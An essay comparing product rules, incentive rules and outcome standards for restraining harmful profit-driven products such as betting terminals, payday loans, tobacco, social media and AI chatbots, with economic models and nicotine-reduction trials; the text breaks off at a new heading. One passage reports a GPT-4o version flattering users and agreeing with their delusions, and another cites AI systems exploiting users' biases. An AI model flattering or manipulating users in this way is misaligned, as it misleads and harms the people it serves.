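# Regulating the outputs of profit-driven technology or the incentives behind it: which works better

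## Two ways to restrain a harmful product

Some products earn money for the companies that sell them but harm many of the people who use them. Cigarettes are the clearest example, and critics say the same of gambling machines, high-cost loans, social media and, more recently, AI chatbots. A government that wants to reduce the harm without banning the product can write rules for the product or change what the company earns from selling it.

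Gambling machines are a simple example of this choice. British betting shops have fixed-odds betting terminals, machines for playing roulette and similar games, on which customers could once stake up to £100 on a single spin. The minister responsible, Tracey Crouch, objected to how fast people could lose large sums, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Curbs to be placed on stakes at fixed odds betting terminals*. The government cut the maximum to £2, and the cap took effect on 1 April 2019, according to the Gambling Commission's *Impact of B2 stake change*. In the UK government's *Government to cut Fixed Odds Betting Terminals maximum stake*, ministers spoke of protecting consumers while keeping "a sector that can grow and contribute to the economy".

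They could instead have left the design alone and targeted the money the machines earned. Operators already pay a duty on these machines, as the Gambling Commission's *B2 gaming machines* notes, and Parliament could have raised it. It could also have let people who lost heavily sue the operator, or changed who owns the machines. In New Zealand, "corporate societies" run the slot machines in pubs and clubs to raise money for community and other non-commercial purposes. Matamata-Piako District Council tells applicants that a society must return at least 40% of the profits to such purposes. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Gambling in Pubs and Clubs (Class 4)* adds that clubs may spend the proceeds on their own activities, while societies with machines in privately owned venues distribute theirs to charities.

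### Product rules, incentive rules and outcome standards

Regulating outputs means writing product rules, which set what a product may be or do, or who may buy it. Examples include the £2 stake limit, seat-belt requirements, age limits and bans on particular features of an app. Incentive rules change what a firm, its owners or its staff gain from selling the harmful product. They include taxes, liability for damages, bans on sales commissions, non-profit ownership and limits on profit.

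An outcome standard sets a target for the harm itself, lets the company choose how to reach it, and penalises the company for missing it. Tobacco policy comes close to having one. Plans for a tobacco "endgame" typically aim for a smoking rate below some threshold, such as 5%, as Maddox and Bradbrook note in *Abolition by design* (2026). That threshold is a goal for governments, but it would become an outcome standard if a law made cigarette companies pay for each year the smoking rate stayed above it.

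A product rule fixes what the customer can get and on what terms, while an incentive rule leaves that open and changes what the seller makes from it. Both can cost the seller money, because product rules are often backed by fines. But a betting shop that pays its gaming duty has obeyed the law, whereas one that accepts an illegal £5 stake has broken it even if it pays the fine, and can lose its licence.

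Price caps only just meet the test for product rules. Since January 2015 the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, has limited interest and fees on payday loans to 0.8% per day of the sum borrowed, and default charges to £15. A borrower never pays more in interest and fees than the amount of the loan. The cap fixes the terms of the loan, but it also removes the lender's reward for letting a debt grow. The scheme in *Reducing tobacco supplier profits and pricing power* is even closer to being an incentive rule, since it would cap the wholesale price of tobacco to squeeze the industry's margins and raise tobacco tax. A direct cap on profits, which Maddox and Bradbrook propose, is an incentive rule.

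Liability for a bad design is an incentive rule. The person who sues has to point to a feature of the product, but the company may keep that feature if it earns more than the damages cost. Many supporters of liability still want it because they hope to change the product. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Facebook for 15 years, argues in the Nepali Times' *Social media age bans won’t make children safer* that product liability would force companies to remove addictive features. Lawsuits can also end in direct orders about design. When Meta agreed in August 2026 to a $17 billion settlement over social media addiction, it also agreed to stop showing minors the number of "likes" on Facebook and Instagram, a change that Rosenstein (2026) singles out for praise in *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People*. The settlement therefore combined an incentive rule, the payment, with a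 product rule, the hidden like count. Such combinations are common enough that the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Framework for Remedy* (2025) draws on nearly 100 remedies and settlements to catalogue the changes, other than payments, that a court could order from a platform.

An excise tax, which a government charges on each unit sold, is an incentive rule, but it can raise the buyer's price as well as cut the seller's return. If a cigarette company passes on the whole tax, it earns as much per packet as before and loses profit only because it sells fewer packets. It can also raise the price by more than the tax and keep the difference, which *Understanding tobacco industry pricing strategy and whether it undermines tobacco tax policy* calls overshifting. Specialists interviewed for *Experts’ views on how to design a tobacco control fund* similarly expected tobacco companies to bear a levy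 only if the government also controlled retail prices. A fall in smoking after a tax rise is therefore good evidence of how smokers respond to higher prices, but weak evidence of what happens when a seller has less to gain.

| Instrument | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Product rule | £2 maximum stake on British betting terminals |
| Ban on a feature | Product rule | The European Commission's proposed ban on fake notifications |
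| Safety standard | Product rule | Seat belts in cars |
| Price cap | Product rule; also removes a reward | 0.8% a day on British payday loans |
| Excise tax | Incentive rule; also raises the buyer's price | Tobacco duty |
| Liability | Incentive rule; a feature triggers it | Meta's $17 billion settlement |
| Limit on a source of revenue | Incentive rule | A privacy law that makes targeted advertising less profitable |
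| Ban on commissions | Incentive rule | An adviser may take no payment from the lender whose loan the adviser recommends |
| Non-profit ownership | Incentive rule | New Zealand's corporate societies |
| Target for the harm, with a penalty | Outcome standard | A smoking rate below 5%, with a charge on manufacturers for missing it |

### The case for product rules

If one company drops a feature that harms customers but keeps them spending, it loses business to rivals that keep the feature. No company therefore wants to go first, even if all of them would prefer a market without it. A rule that binds every seller solves this problem, because no company loses business to a competitor by dropping the feature. Economists have formal models of when such rules work.

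The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *The case for regulating AI companions*, applies the reasoning to chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that it would agree with their delusions. The company toned down the flattery and blamed the way it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Goedecke doubts that this was only a mistake. GPT-4o was the free model for a mass audience, and flattery helped it appeal to them. OpenAI's o3 model, which professionals used for work, flattered much less, since flattery would have made it less useful. Then Elon Musk's company xAI added a "companions" mode to its chatbot Grok, with a sexualised anime character as the default female companion. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI would also enter the market if the mode made money. He thinks a large developer entering the market is more dangerous than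 the small sites that came before, because large developers can train models directly on what keeps users talking.

Goedecke would regulate the development of AI products the way governments regulate construction. A building code stops builders from skipping the steps that make a house safe, without requiring them to stop wanting profit. Goedecke sees no need to regulate AI research to prevent a superintelligent system from taking over. Someone who favours incentive rules could accept all of Goedecke's explanation of why chatbots flatter and disagree only about the remedy.

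O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025), in *Digital Platform Safety and The Problem of Variable Costs*, also want minimum standards, but for nearly the opposite reason. They blame a lack of competition. Safety on a large platform often requires human moderators and fact-checkers, who are expensive, and dissatisfied users have no comparable service to move to. If more safety raised profits, they reason, the platforms would already have supplied it. They compare the platforms to carmakers before regulators required seat belts. A legal minimum would help whether or not platforms face strong competition, so it appeals to people who disagree about the cause of the problem.

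Their article also explains why a government might leave the profit motive in place above the floor. Where buyers can judge quality, companies earn more by providing it, which is why shops stock both cheap and expensive ice cream and why people buy cars other than the cheapest. The profit motive does not lead companies to provide qualities that buyers cannot judge, such as a social network's effect on the user's own mental health. A product rule can deal with those and leave the company to compete on the rest, whereas a tax or a change of owner affects the whole business, including the parts customers like.

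Product rules are also easier to check. An inspector can see whether a machine accepts a £5 stake, but not why the operator wanted it to. The Integrity Institute's *Focus on Features*, a guide for lawmakers and product managers, traces online harm mainly to platform design, arguing that regulators can describe and regulate a feature uniformly. One entry, *Limit Time on Platform*, proposes an enforced time limit to address addiction and "self-harm amplification", and classes the limit as technically straightforward, easy to abandon and suitable for legislation. The institute's *Executive Summary For Lawmakers* predicts that restrictions on features would be quick to introduce and would cut harm dramatically, and it lists changes to liability law among the approaches that have failed. The guide counts a platform's business model as part of its design, so this approach leaves some room for rules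 about revenue.

The European Commission took up part of the idea in its proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. The Act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban ten dark patterns, interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the list. Existing law often covered these tricks already, but regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the tricks spread.

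### The case for incentive rules

Other writers regard the bad feature as a symptom of the incentives behind it. Kristen Collins of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, makes this argument in the Niskanen Center's *For better tech, we must think bigger than content moderation*. Most large online services make their money from advertising. Advertisers pay for clicks, so the companies track their users to learn what will hold their attention, and that aim shapes the whole product. Removing one feature or one kind of objectionable material leaves the companies with the same reason to make the next one.

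Collins mainly criticizes laws about content, and the chief example is FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 US law that exposed websites to liability for material promoting sex trafficking. Collins writes that platforms moved overseas and people in the trade turned to encrypted and disappearing messages, which made evidence harder for the authorities to collect. This is substitution, in which firms or users move from a restricted product or feature to an unrestricted one. The example is also a problem for advocates of incentive rules, because FOSTA-SESTA worked through liability, and people can evade badly aimed liability as easily as a badly aimed ban.

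Collins wants a federal privacy law. Companies could collect only the data they need to run a service and would have to ask before collecting more. Autoplay and endless feeds would stay lawful, but advertisers would have less data for targeting, so holding a user's attention would presumably be less profitable. The law would take the form of a limit on conduct but would work by changing incentives. Collins does not call for a ban on online advertising.

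European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar diagnosis before the Commission published its proposal. In *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) describe addictive design (features such as autoplay and reward streaks that keep people online longer than they intend) as a commercial strategy. Companies tune their services so that people return more often, stay longer and are more likely to click. They write that the aim is not to police individual features, but most of their requests are product rules. They ask for bans on infinite scroll without controls, streaks that penalise a break and paid loot boxes (random prizes in video games), and they want other engagement features off until the user turns them on. Their main request aimed at revenue is a ban on advertising that relies on unlawful tracking.

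Supporters of product rules have a legal answer to companies that replace a banned design with a similar one. Once an authority has found that a company used an unfair design, the law would presume that any materially similar design the company uses later is also unlawful. This is meant to stop the company from bringing the design back under a new name. If regulators could make this work, product rules might keep pace with companies that search for the next feature, and the argument for regulating the profit motive would be much weaker.

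Tobacco campaigners have taken the incentive argument furthest. In *Curing the Addiction to Profits*, Callard, Thompson and Collishaw (2005) argue that a corporation's legal duty to serve its shareholders means, in practice, maximising profit. Decent staff cannot override that duty, and if one company left the market, another would replace it. Callard and colleagues therefore expect cigarette makers to find a more ingenious way around each health measure. They class tobacco taxes with health warnings and advertising bans, as measures that act on smokers without changing the companies' purpose. They propose that Canada buy its cigarette companies, which they estimate would cost between nothing and C$15 billion, and hand them to an enterprise with a legal mandate to reduce smoking. Two decades later, Maddox and Bradbrook see the same pattern, as companies have met tobacco control with new products,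 new markets and interference in policy. The campaign group ASH (2026) compares the industry to the Hydra, which grew new heads whenever one was cut off. Maddox and Bradbrook want governments to cap the industry's profits and production and then end both.

Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's like button, supports regulating AI but expects companies to skirt regulation, exploit its loopholes and buy influence over the people who write it. Rosenstein therefore wants to change what the economy rewards, and cites cigarette taxes as a small example.

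Supporters of product rules cannot easily dismiss that last complaint, about influence. O'Grady and Scott Morton, who favour such rules, accept that a platform that would lose money if it were made safe has both a motive to block regulation and the money to do it. The Digital Fairness Act is a milder case. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models, and settled largely for an off switch. Taking the business model as given may also limit which product rules a government is willing to write.

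### What each side has to show

Most of these writers agree that the pursuit of revenue helps produce harmful features. The Toda Peace Institute's *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance* goes further and treats monetisation, data collection, recommendation systems and interface design as one connected system, so regulating any one of them affects the others. The writers disagree about how companies and customers respond to a rule, and evidence can settle much of this disagreement.

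Supporters of product rules have to show that the rules reduce total harm, not just use of the restricted feature. The £2 stake limit, for example, failed if gamblers bet the same money on other machines or on their phones. Regulators must also be able to write such rules, enforce them and revise them about as fast as companies find replacements.

Supporters of incentive rules have to show that sellers who gain less from a harm cause less of it. This can be tested where private companies, non-profits and state monopolies sell the same product. There are reasons to doubt the claim. Sellers may pass a tax on to buyers. A New Zealand corporate society funds its grants from gamblers' losses and may come to depend on those losses as much as any shareholder does. Nicotine is addictive whoever sells it. Where a weaker incentive does reduce harm, it should not take away more of what users value in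 the product than a rule against one feature would have.

The rules being compared also have to be similar in strength. Comparing a £2 limit on gambling stakes with a token tax, or an on-screen reminder with a government buyout of an entire industry, would mostly show how forcefully the government had acted.

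## What economic models predict

Economists have compared taxes, limits and lawsuits for decades, mostly as ways to control pollution and accidents. Their models usually contain one regulator and one or two firms that care only about profit. Real markets are more complicated, but the models show which conditions favour an incentive rule and which favour a product rule.

### Pigou's tax on harm

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave his name to taxes that charge firms for the harm they do to other people. A factory pays for its coal and its workers but not for the illness its smoke causes, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for everything. A tax equal to the missing cost corrects this. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, use the standard formula:

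T = SMC − PMC

The social marginal cost (SMC) is what one more unit costs everybody, and the private marginal cost (PMC) is the part that falls on the firm. The right tax is the difference between the two at the efficient quantity, where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs society. Suppose that at that quantity an extra hour on an app costs the company 2p to supply and does 5p of harm to other people. The SMC is 7p, the PMC is 2p, and the right tax is 5p an hour.

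A Pigouvian tax lets the firm decide how to respond. If the tax is based on harm, the firm pays less whenever it reduces harm, including in ways the regulator never thought of. If it is based on sales or hours of use, the tax gives the firm no reason to make each hour safer.

Pigou's argument assumes that the regulator can put a price on the harm and that the harm falls on outsiders. With addictive products, much of it falls on the users themselves. Economists call these harms "internalities", and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) applies the term to AI systems that exploit people's biases and lead them to make choices that leave them worse off. A tax can correct an internality too, but the regulator then has to know how far people misjudge their own interests, and their spending is a poor guide to that. *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for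 Antitrust Enforcement* (Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein, 2022) points out that economists normally take higher output as a sign that consumers are better off, and that this inference is unreliable for addictive products, which people may keep using while wanting to stop.

### Weitzman's comparison of taxes and limits

With a tax, the government sets a price and lets the firm choose how much to produce, while with a limit it sets the amount itself. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two to see which works better. If the government knew all the costs and benefits, the choice would not matter, because every limit has a matching tax that leads the firm to the same output. It matters because governments have to set a rule before they know what compliance will cost.

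Weitzman treats the regulated activity as something good, such as clean air, in quantity q. For an addictive product, q could be the amount of harmful design that a company removes. Removing it brings a benefit B(q) and has a cost C(q). The advantage of a tax over a limit is then approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the government's uncertainty about the firm's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, and C″ is how steeply that cost rises. B″ is how the benefit of one more unit changes as q grows. It is negative because the first improvements help most. The tax works better when Δ is positive, and the limit works better when Δ is negative.

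The formula gives Δ, the expected advantage of a tax over a limit, as a gain minus a loss. Under a tax, the firm does more when compliance is cheap and less when it is expensive, which saves σ²/2C″ on average. But the government no longer knows how much compliance it will get, which lowers the expected benefit by σ²|B″|/2C″². If σ² is 4 and C″ is 2, the tax works better when B″ is −1 (Δ = 0.5), and the limit works better when B″ is −3 (Δ = −0.5).

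A tax is better if every unit does about the same harm, but a limit is better if harm jumps beyond some point, because a small miss can then do a lot of damage. Weitzman's examples of such jumps include the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft, where offering airlines a price might bring too few planes or too many. Uncertainty about the size of the benefit doesn't affect the choice unless it is correlated with cost, so doubt about how harmful social media is does not by itself favour either instrument.

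Weitzman also thought limits were often the safer choice when the government is unsure of the shapes of the cost and benefit curves. If marginal cost is nearly flat, a slightly wrong price can produce far too much or far too little. A tax becomes more attractive when there are many firms with independent costs, because the firms that can comply cheaply will make most of the reductions. Weitzman left enforcement out of his analysis but noted that it could determine which approach is better. For example, it is hard to measure the pollution seeping from an open-pit mine, but much easier to check whether the mine has adopted the required technology.

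The basic model also has only one activity to regulate, so Weitzman's formula does not account for firms that respond to a limit by switching to another harmful activity.

### Shavell on liability and safety rules

Liability works like a tax that a firm pays only after the harm, and only if somebody sues and wins. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

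Companies often know their own products better than regulators do, which favours liability. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones has to set a single standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. But liability deters small firms less, because they can lose only what they have. Suppose a start-up with £1 million in assets sells a product that has a one-in-ten chance of causing £20 million of harm. The expected harm is £2 million, but the start-up's own expected loss is only £100,000. A large settlement that a company of Meta's size could pay would bankrupt a small maker of companion chatbots.

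Liability also deters firms less when victims cannot trace the harm. If only a fifth of them can show what caused their injury, the firm pays 20p for each £1 of harm. This is a serious problem for products that cause harm slowly. A teenager who becomes depressed may have used several apps for years and had other troubles as well, which makes the cause hard to show.

A firm's incentive to take care depends partly on the legal standard. Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took too little care. Even a firm with few assets therefore has a fairly strong reason to take proper care under a negligence rule.

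In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither liability nor regulation produces the right amount of care by itself, because regulators know too little about individual risks and firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. Using both is generally better. A safety standard makes firms that lawsuits would not deter take at least some care, and liability gives other firms a reason to do more than the standard requires.

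### Unmeasured tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. A school that pays teachers by test results will get better results, but probably less of whatever the tests miss. This trade-off helps explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

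Take two tasks that compete for a worker's effort. A unit of effort on them is worth B1 and B2 to the employer, who can measure only the first. Suppose each extra unit of effort on the measured task takes half a unit away from the other. In a simple version of the model, the best commission on the measured task is

b = (B1 − ½B2) / (1 + ¾rσ²)

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the error in the measurement. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best commission is zero. The model assumes that the worker will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus. If that is wrong, a fixed wage buys very little work.

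Both sides of the debate over product rules can find support in economic models. A commission rewards a seller much more for sales than for the customer's welfare, so removing it may help, even though the seller then has less reason to work hard. But regulators, like employers, can act only on what they can measure. If a regulator taxes or bans one harm, the firm may do more of another that the regulator does not measure.

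### A firm with two addictive features

An invented example shows how these effects interact. Suppose an app company can add two addictive features, such as autoplay and reward streaks, in amounts x1 and x2. It chooses them to maximise

12(x1 + x2) − ½x1² − ½x2² − ½x1x2

The first term is revenue, and each unit of either feature brings in 12. The rest is cost, which rises faster the more of a feature the company adds. The last term makes the features partial substitutes, since having more of one makes the other cost more to add, perhaps because they need the same engineers.

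An extra unit of x1 adds 12 − x1 − ½x2 to profit, and the same formula with x1 and x2 swapped applies to x2. The company increases both until another unit of either adds nothing, which gives 8 of each and a profit of 96. If the government bans x1, an extra unit of x2 adds 12 − x2, so the company raises x2 to 12. The ban removes 8 units of x1 but leads to 4 more of x2, so substitution cancels half the gain. The share canceled equals the size of the coefficient on x1x2 in the profit function, ranging from none at 0 to all at 1.

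If a 25% levy on revenue replaces the ban, each unit brings in 9 instead of 12, and the company picks 6 and 6. The total is 12, the same as under the ban. A 25% tax on pure profit doesn't change the company's choice, because the company keeps three-quarters of whatever profit it makes, and 8 and 8 still earns the most.

The levy works only because the company cannot deduct its costs. If the squared terms represented revenue lost when annoyed users leave, the levy would be a tax on profit, and the company would stay at 8 and 8.

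So far a unit of either feature has counted the same. Suppose instead that each unit of x1 causes 3 units of harm and each unit of x2 causes 1.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a tax on pure profit | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Ban on x1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ban on x2 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| 25% levy on revenue | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Pigouvian tax of 3 on x1 and 1 on x2 | 4⅔ | 8⅔ | 13⅓ | 22⅔ |

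Banning the more harmful feature works far better than the levy, but banning the other one does more harm than not regulating the company at all. The levy gives a middling result, but it does not require the government to know which feature is worse.

The Pigouvian tax leaves more harm than the ban on x1 because it makes the firm weigh harm against profit. Profit plus tax receipts minus harm is 64 with no rule, 60 with the ban on x1, 66 with the levy and 68⅔ with the Pigouvian tax. If each unit did twice as much harm, the totals would be 48 with the ban, 42 with the levy and 32 with no rule. Many people would object to counting profit from addiction as a gain, and on that view the ban on x1 is the best option in both cases.

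If the company has n features of the same kind to choose from, it uses 24n/(n+1) units in total, which is 16 with two features, 18 with three and about 21.8 with ten. Banning one of ten reduces the total only to 21.6, whereas the levy cuts it by a quarter however many features there are. This is the tobacco campaigners' Hydra argument in mathematical form, and it assumes that new features are as easy to find and as profitable as the old ones.

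The levy can also reduce the useful quality of the company's app. Suppose quality, q, brings in revenue of 12q and costs ½q² to provide. The company picks q = 12 with no regulation, and a ban on x1 doesn't change that. The levy applies to all revenue, so it cuts q to 9. The levy would have to be 62.5% to reduce harm as much as the ban does, and q would then fall to 4.5. A levy only on revenue from the addictive features would leave q at 12. A government that wants a levy therefore needs a tax base that separates the harmful part of the business from the useful part.

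### A tax on digital advertising

Some economists think advertising revenue is close to such a base. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson propose taxing digital advertising but not subscription income. They expect this to push media companies towards subscriptions, where income depends on lasting quality. According to an MIT Sloan summary, the tax would have a $500 million threshold to protect new companies, and it would apply to revenue because companies can too easily hide profits offshore.

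*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) provides the theoretical support. In its model, a firm advertises its product on a platform. The ads contain some real information but sometimes make the product look good to a user it does not suit. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, and naive users underestimate it.

In a model with linear demand, advertising does not change how much sophisticated users buy on average, because some learn that the product suits them and buy more, while others buy less by the same amount. Naive users buy more as they see more ads. The advertiser is therefore paying for the mistakes of naive users, and the platform designs its service around them. In the basic version of the model, unless naive users are almost as well informed as sophisticated ones, the platform shows so many ads that sophisticated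 users stay away. Naive users end up worse off than if the platform did not exist, and so do sophisticated users, because the extra demand lets the advertiser raise its price for everyone.

Competition between platforms may reduce the number of ads, but it does not make them less misleading. Two firms with identical products would normally cut their prices to cost, but ads keep prices higher by leading users to see the products as different. When a platform can also choose how misleading the ads are, it chooses the most misleading version.

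The best workable policy in this model allows some advertising, because ads inform people. It taxes advertising above a certain level and subsidises both the product and free access to the platform. A flat tax on advertising revenue is simpler and also raises welfare, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove this only for rates above some threshold. Their worked example suggests that a low tax would not change the number of ads on an ad-funded platform with no costs to deduct, because the same number would still bring in the most money. The platform would switch to subscriptions only if the rate were high enough to make them more profitable than ads. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate that rate and describe their policy analysis as qualitative.

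Models with other assumptions give more mixed results. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) assume that ads simply raise what people will pay. In their example, a monopolist charges 0.50 without ads, 0.57 when ads affect all buyers equally and about 0.82 when it can target each buyer. Finer rules about whom firms may target, and how much they may influence those buyers, can make consumers better off than they would be with no advertising. An outright ban or a tax can reduce the damage but cannot achieve that gain.

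*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) finds that platforms invest less in the quality of their content when ads become more profitable. Profitable ads lead a platform to open more of its content to people who pay little or nothing, and improving that content makes it harder to charge everyone else. A tax on ads might therefore improve quality, unlike the general levy in the worked example. But Ichihashi and colleagues note that an earlier model by Choi and Jeon predicts the opposite for platforms that both charge users and show ads.

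A government could also cap the amount of advertising, which is a product rule. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models this for AI chatbots with advertising and subscription plans. A cap can help users, but slightly tightening it raises the combined gains of users and platform only if ads severely damage the service (a damage parameter above about 0.96), and even then only for some subscription plans. The calculation covers only small changes, so a much stricter cap might still be beneficial.

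### A tax on attention

Belgroun and colleagues would tax the capture of attention directly. They accept that the harm is hard to price, and they discuss a substitute that Carnovale and Ramirez proposed in 2022. The platform pays nothing for a user who spends less than a set time on it. For a user who spends longer, it pays an amount that grows with the extra time:

T = Σ f(xᵢ − x̄)

Here xᵢ is the time user i spends, x̄ is the threshold, and the sum covers everyone above it. The rate depends on the revenue from that extra time, not on the harm it does. If the tax took all of that revenue, the platform would have no financial reason to keep anyone past the threshold. The platform might, for example, stop sending notifications to people close to the threshold. Belgroun and colleagues add a similar charge for notifications above a set number.

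This tax is vulnerable to the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. It counts minutes, so a platform could fit more ads into each minute. The platform could also try harder to engage light users, whose time is untaxed until they reach the threshold. The tax treats an hour of a good YouTube course the same as an hour of short clips. Belgroun and colleagues recognise that difficulty and the need to allow for benefits such as access to information, but they give no formula for either.

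### When a weak safety rule backfires

Product rules can go wrong even when every firm obeys them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an AI developer that builds a general system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Each can add safety at a cost that rises with the square of the amount added. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

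Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and, as in the paper's main example, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of about 0.19. If the government requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer adds nothing, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist then adds all 0.49 units and barely breaks even, while the developer's profit rises to about 0.25 and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

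Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard of this kind backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue. Such a standard cannot backfire if it is at least as high as the safety the companies would have reached without it. Rules for both companies can benefit everyone. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both companies benefit because each wanted the other to invest more but could not hold it to a promise.

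Firms in this model earn more from safer products, so the model fits business software better than slot machines or engagement-driven apps, where the harmful feature makes the money. The model also shows that a regulator who sets a rule for one company in a supply chain has to consider what the other companies will stop doing.

Taxes on AI are hard to set when companies and regulators disagree about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society and that regulators cannot see exactly what they believe. A tax on harm does little to deter a developer who expects no harm, and the regulator does not know how high the tax would have to be to change the developer's plans. They propose a two-stage product rule. The regulator first either allows the release or orders a trial with a limited number of users, and after a trial it decides whether the product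 can go on general sale. This gives the best outcome in the model even though the regulator never learns what the developer believes. It would be less useful for harms that take years to appear, because a short trial would miss most of them.

### What the models cannot settle

The models identify which quantities matter but not how large they are. The worked example assumes that half of a ban's effect is lost to substitution. It would be hard to find a better policy than a ban if only a tenth were lost, but a ban would be nearly useless if nine-tenths were lost, unless the banned feature was much more harmful than its substitutes. Researchers have measured substitution in some markets, including tobacco, and the amount may differ for each product. The tax rate at which an advertising tax would start to change a platform's business may also differ, and the digital advertising taxes that some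 governments have passed may offer some evidence about it.

What counts as a benefit is also disputed. An ad can persuade someone to want a product they did not want before. Buying it makes them better off if we judge by their new preference, but may make them worse off if we judge by their old one. Dai and Koh calculate welfare both ways and reach different conclusions about which advertising is best for consumers. We could not choose between the two standards by collecting more sales data.

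Most of the models also assume a regulator who wants only the public good and cannot be lobbied. Weitzman mentioned this problem in a footnote. If an agency sets the tax while the legislature sets the limits, the tax will be easier to adjust but perhaps also easier for special interests to influence. The models do not show which rule would better withstand industry lobbying.

The firms in these models all seek profit, so the models are of little use for predicting what a state monopoly or one of New Zealand's corporate societies would do. But a society that tries to raise as much money as it can will choose the same 8 and 8 as the company in the example.

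## Experiments on product features and on sellers' rewards

How much harm a ban removes depends on how much comes back through substitutes. That amount was an assumption in the models, but researchers can measure part of it with experiments. They randomly assign people to different versions of a product and compare what they do. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the product.

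These experiments can show that a product feature or a seller's reward causes harm, but not how an industry would respond to a law. When researchers slow down a gambling machine for a few hundred players, the manufacturer does not lobby against the change or design a new machine to recover the lost revenue. Customers may still switch to substitutes during an experiment, but researchers often tell them not to or do not track whether they do.

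Experiments on sellers' rewards are rarer than those on product features, because a researcher can hand out altered cigarettes but cannot change what a tobacco company earns. Most study individual salespeople or, more recently, AI models, whose rewards a researcher can set exactly.

### Cigarettes with almost no nicotine

The US Food and Drug Administration gave notice in 2018 that it might limit the nicotine in tobacco, as Lin, Krebs and colleagues (2020) note in *Comparison between Gradual Reduced Nicotine Content and Usual Nicotine Content Groups*. Trials had begun years earlier. Eric Donny and colleagues published the best known in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2015. In it, 840 American smokers with no immediate plans to quit used either their usual brand or one of six experimental cigarettes for six weeks. The experimental ones ranged from 15.8 milligrams of nicotine per gram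 of tobacco, which is about normal, down to 0.4.

In the sixth week, smokers on cigarettes with a normal nicotine level (15.8 mg) smoked 21.3 a day. Those on 5.2 mg cigarettes smoked 20.8, so removing two-thirds of the nicotine made almost no difference. The number fell to 16.5 at 2.4 mg and 14.9 at 0.4 mg, 30% below the normal-nicotine group. Smokers on the 0.4 mg cigarettes also became less dependent, and they did not inhale significantly more smoke to make up for the missing nicotine.

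The benefit seems to begin between 5.2 and 2.4 mg. Weitzman's analysis favours a limit over a tax when missing the target slightly matters this much. A tax on each milligram of nicotine might lead a manufacturer to stop at 5 mg, cutting its tax by two-thirds while selling nearly as many cigarettes as before.

Later trials tested how quickly to cut nicotine. Dorothy Hatsukami and colleagues (2018) assigned 1,250 smokers to an immediate cut to 0.4 mg per gram of tobacco, a gradual cut over 20 weeks or no cut. The immediate cut reduced exposure to the toxic chemicals in smoke more than the gradual cut did, but more people in that group dropped out or also smoked ordinary cigarettes. In Donny's trial too, tests of body fluids suggested that most people given the weakest cigarettes also smoked others.

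Researchers try hard to prevent this. *The effects of reduced nicotine content cigarettes on biomarkers of nicotine* reports on a trial in which smokers with mood or anxiety disorders either stayed on cigarettes with 11.6 mg of nicotine each or moved down in steps over 18 weeks to 0.2 mg. One 11.6 mg cigarette raised blood nicotine about as much as a smoker's own brand, while a 0.2 mg cigarette barely raised it. The researchers supplied the cigarettes free and told participants not to use any other tobacco products, including e-cigarettes. *Racial Differences in Nicotine Reduction* pools two trials of this design, one with smokers who had mental health conditions and one with smokers of low socioeconomic status.

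If a law required very low nicotine, smokers would have to pay for the weak cigarettes, and they could buy e-cigarettes or look for smuggled cigarettes instead. Some switching to e-cigarettes would be welcome, since they expose users to far fewer toxic chemicals than smoke does. The trials show that very low nicotine makes cigarettes less addictive, but they provide little evidence about what tobacco companies would sell instead.

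### Slower machines and smaller stakes

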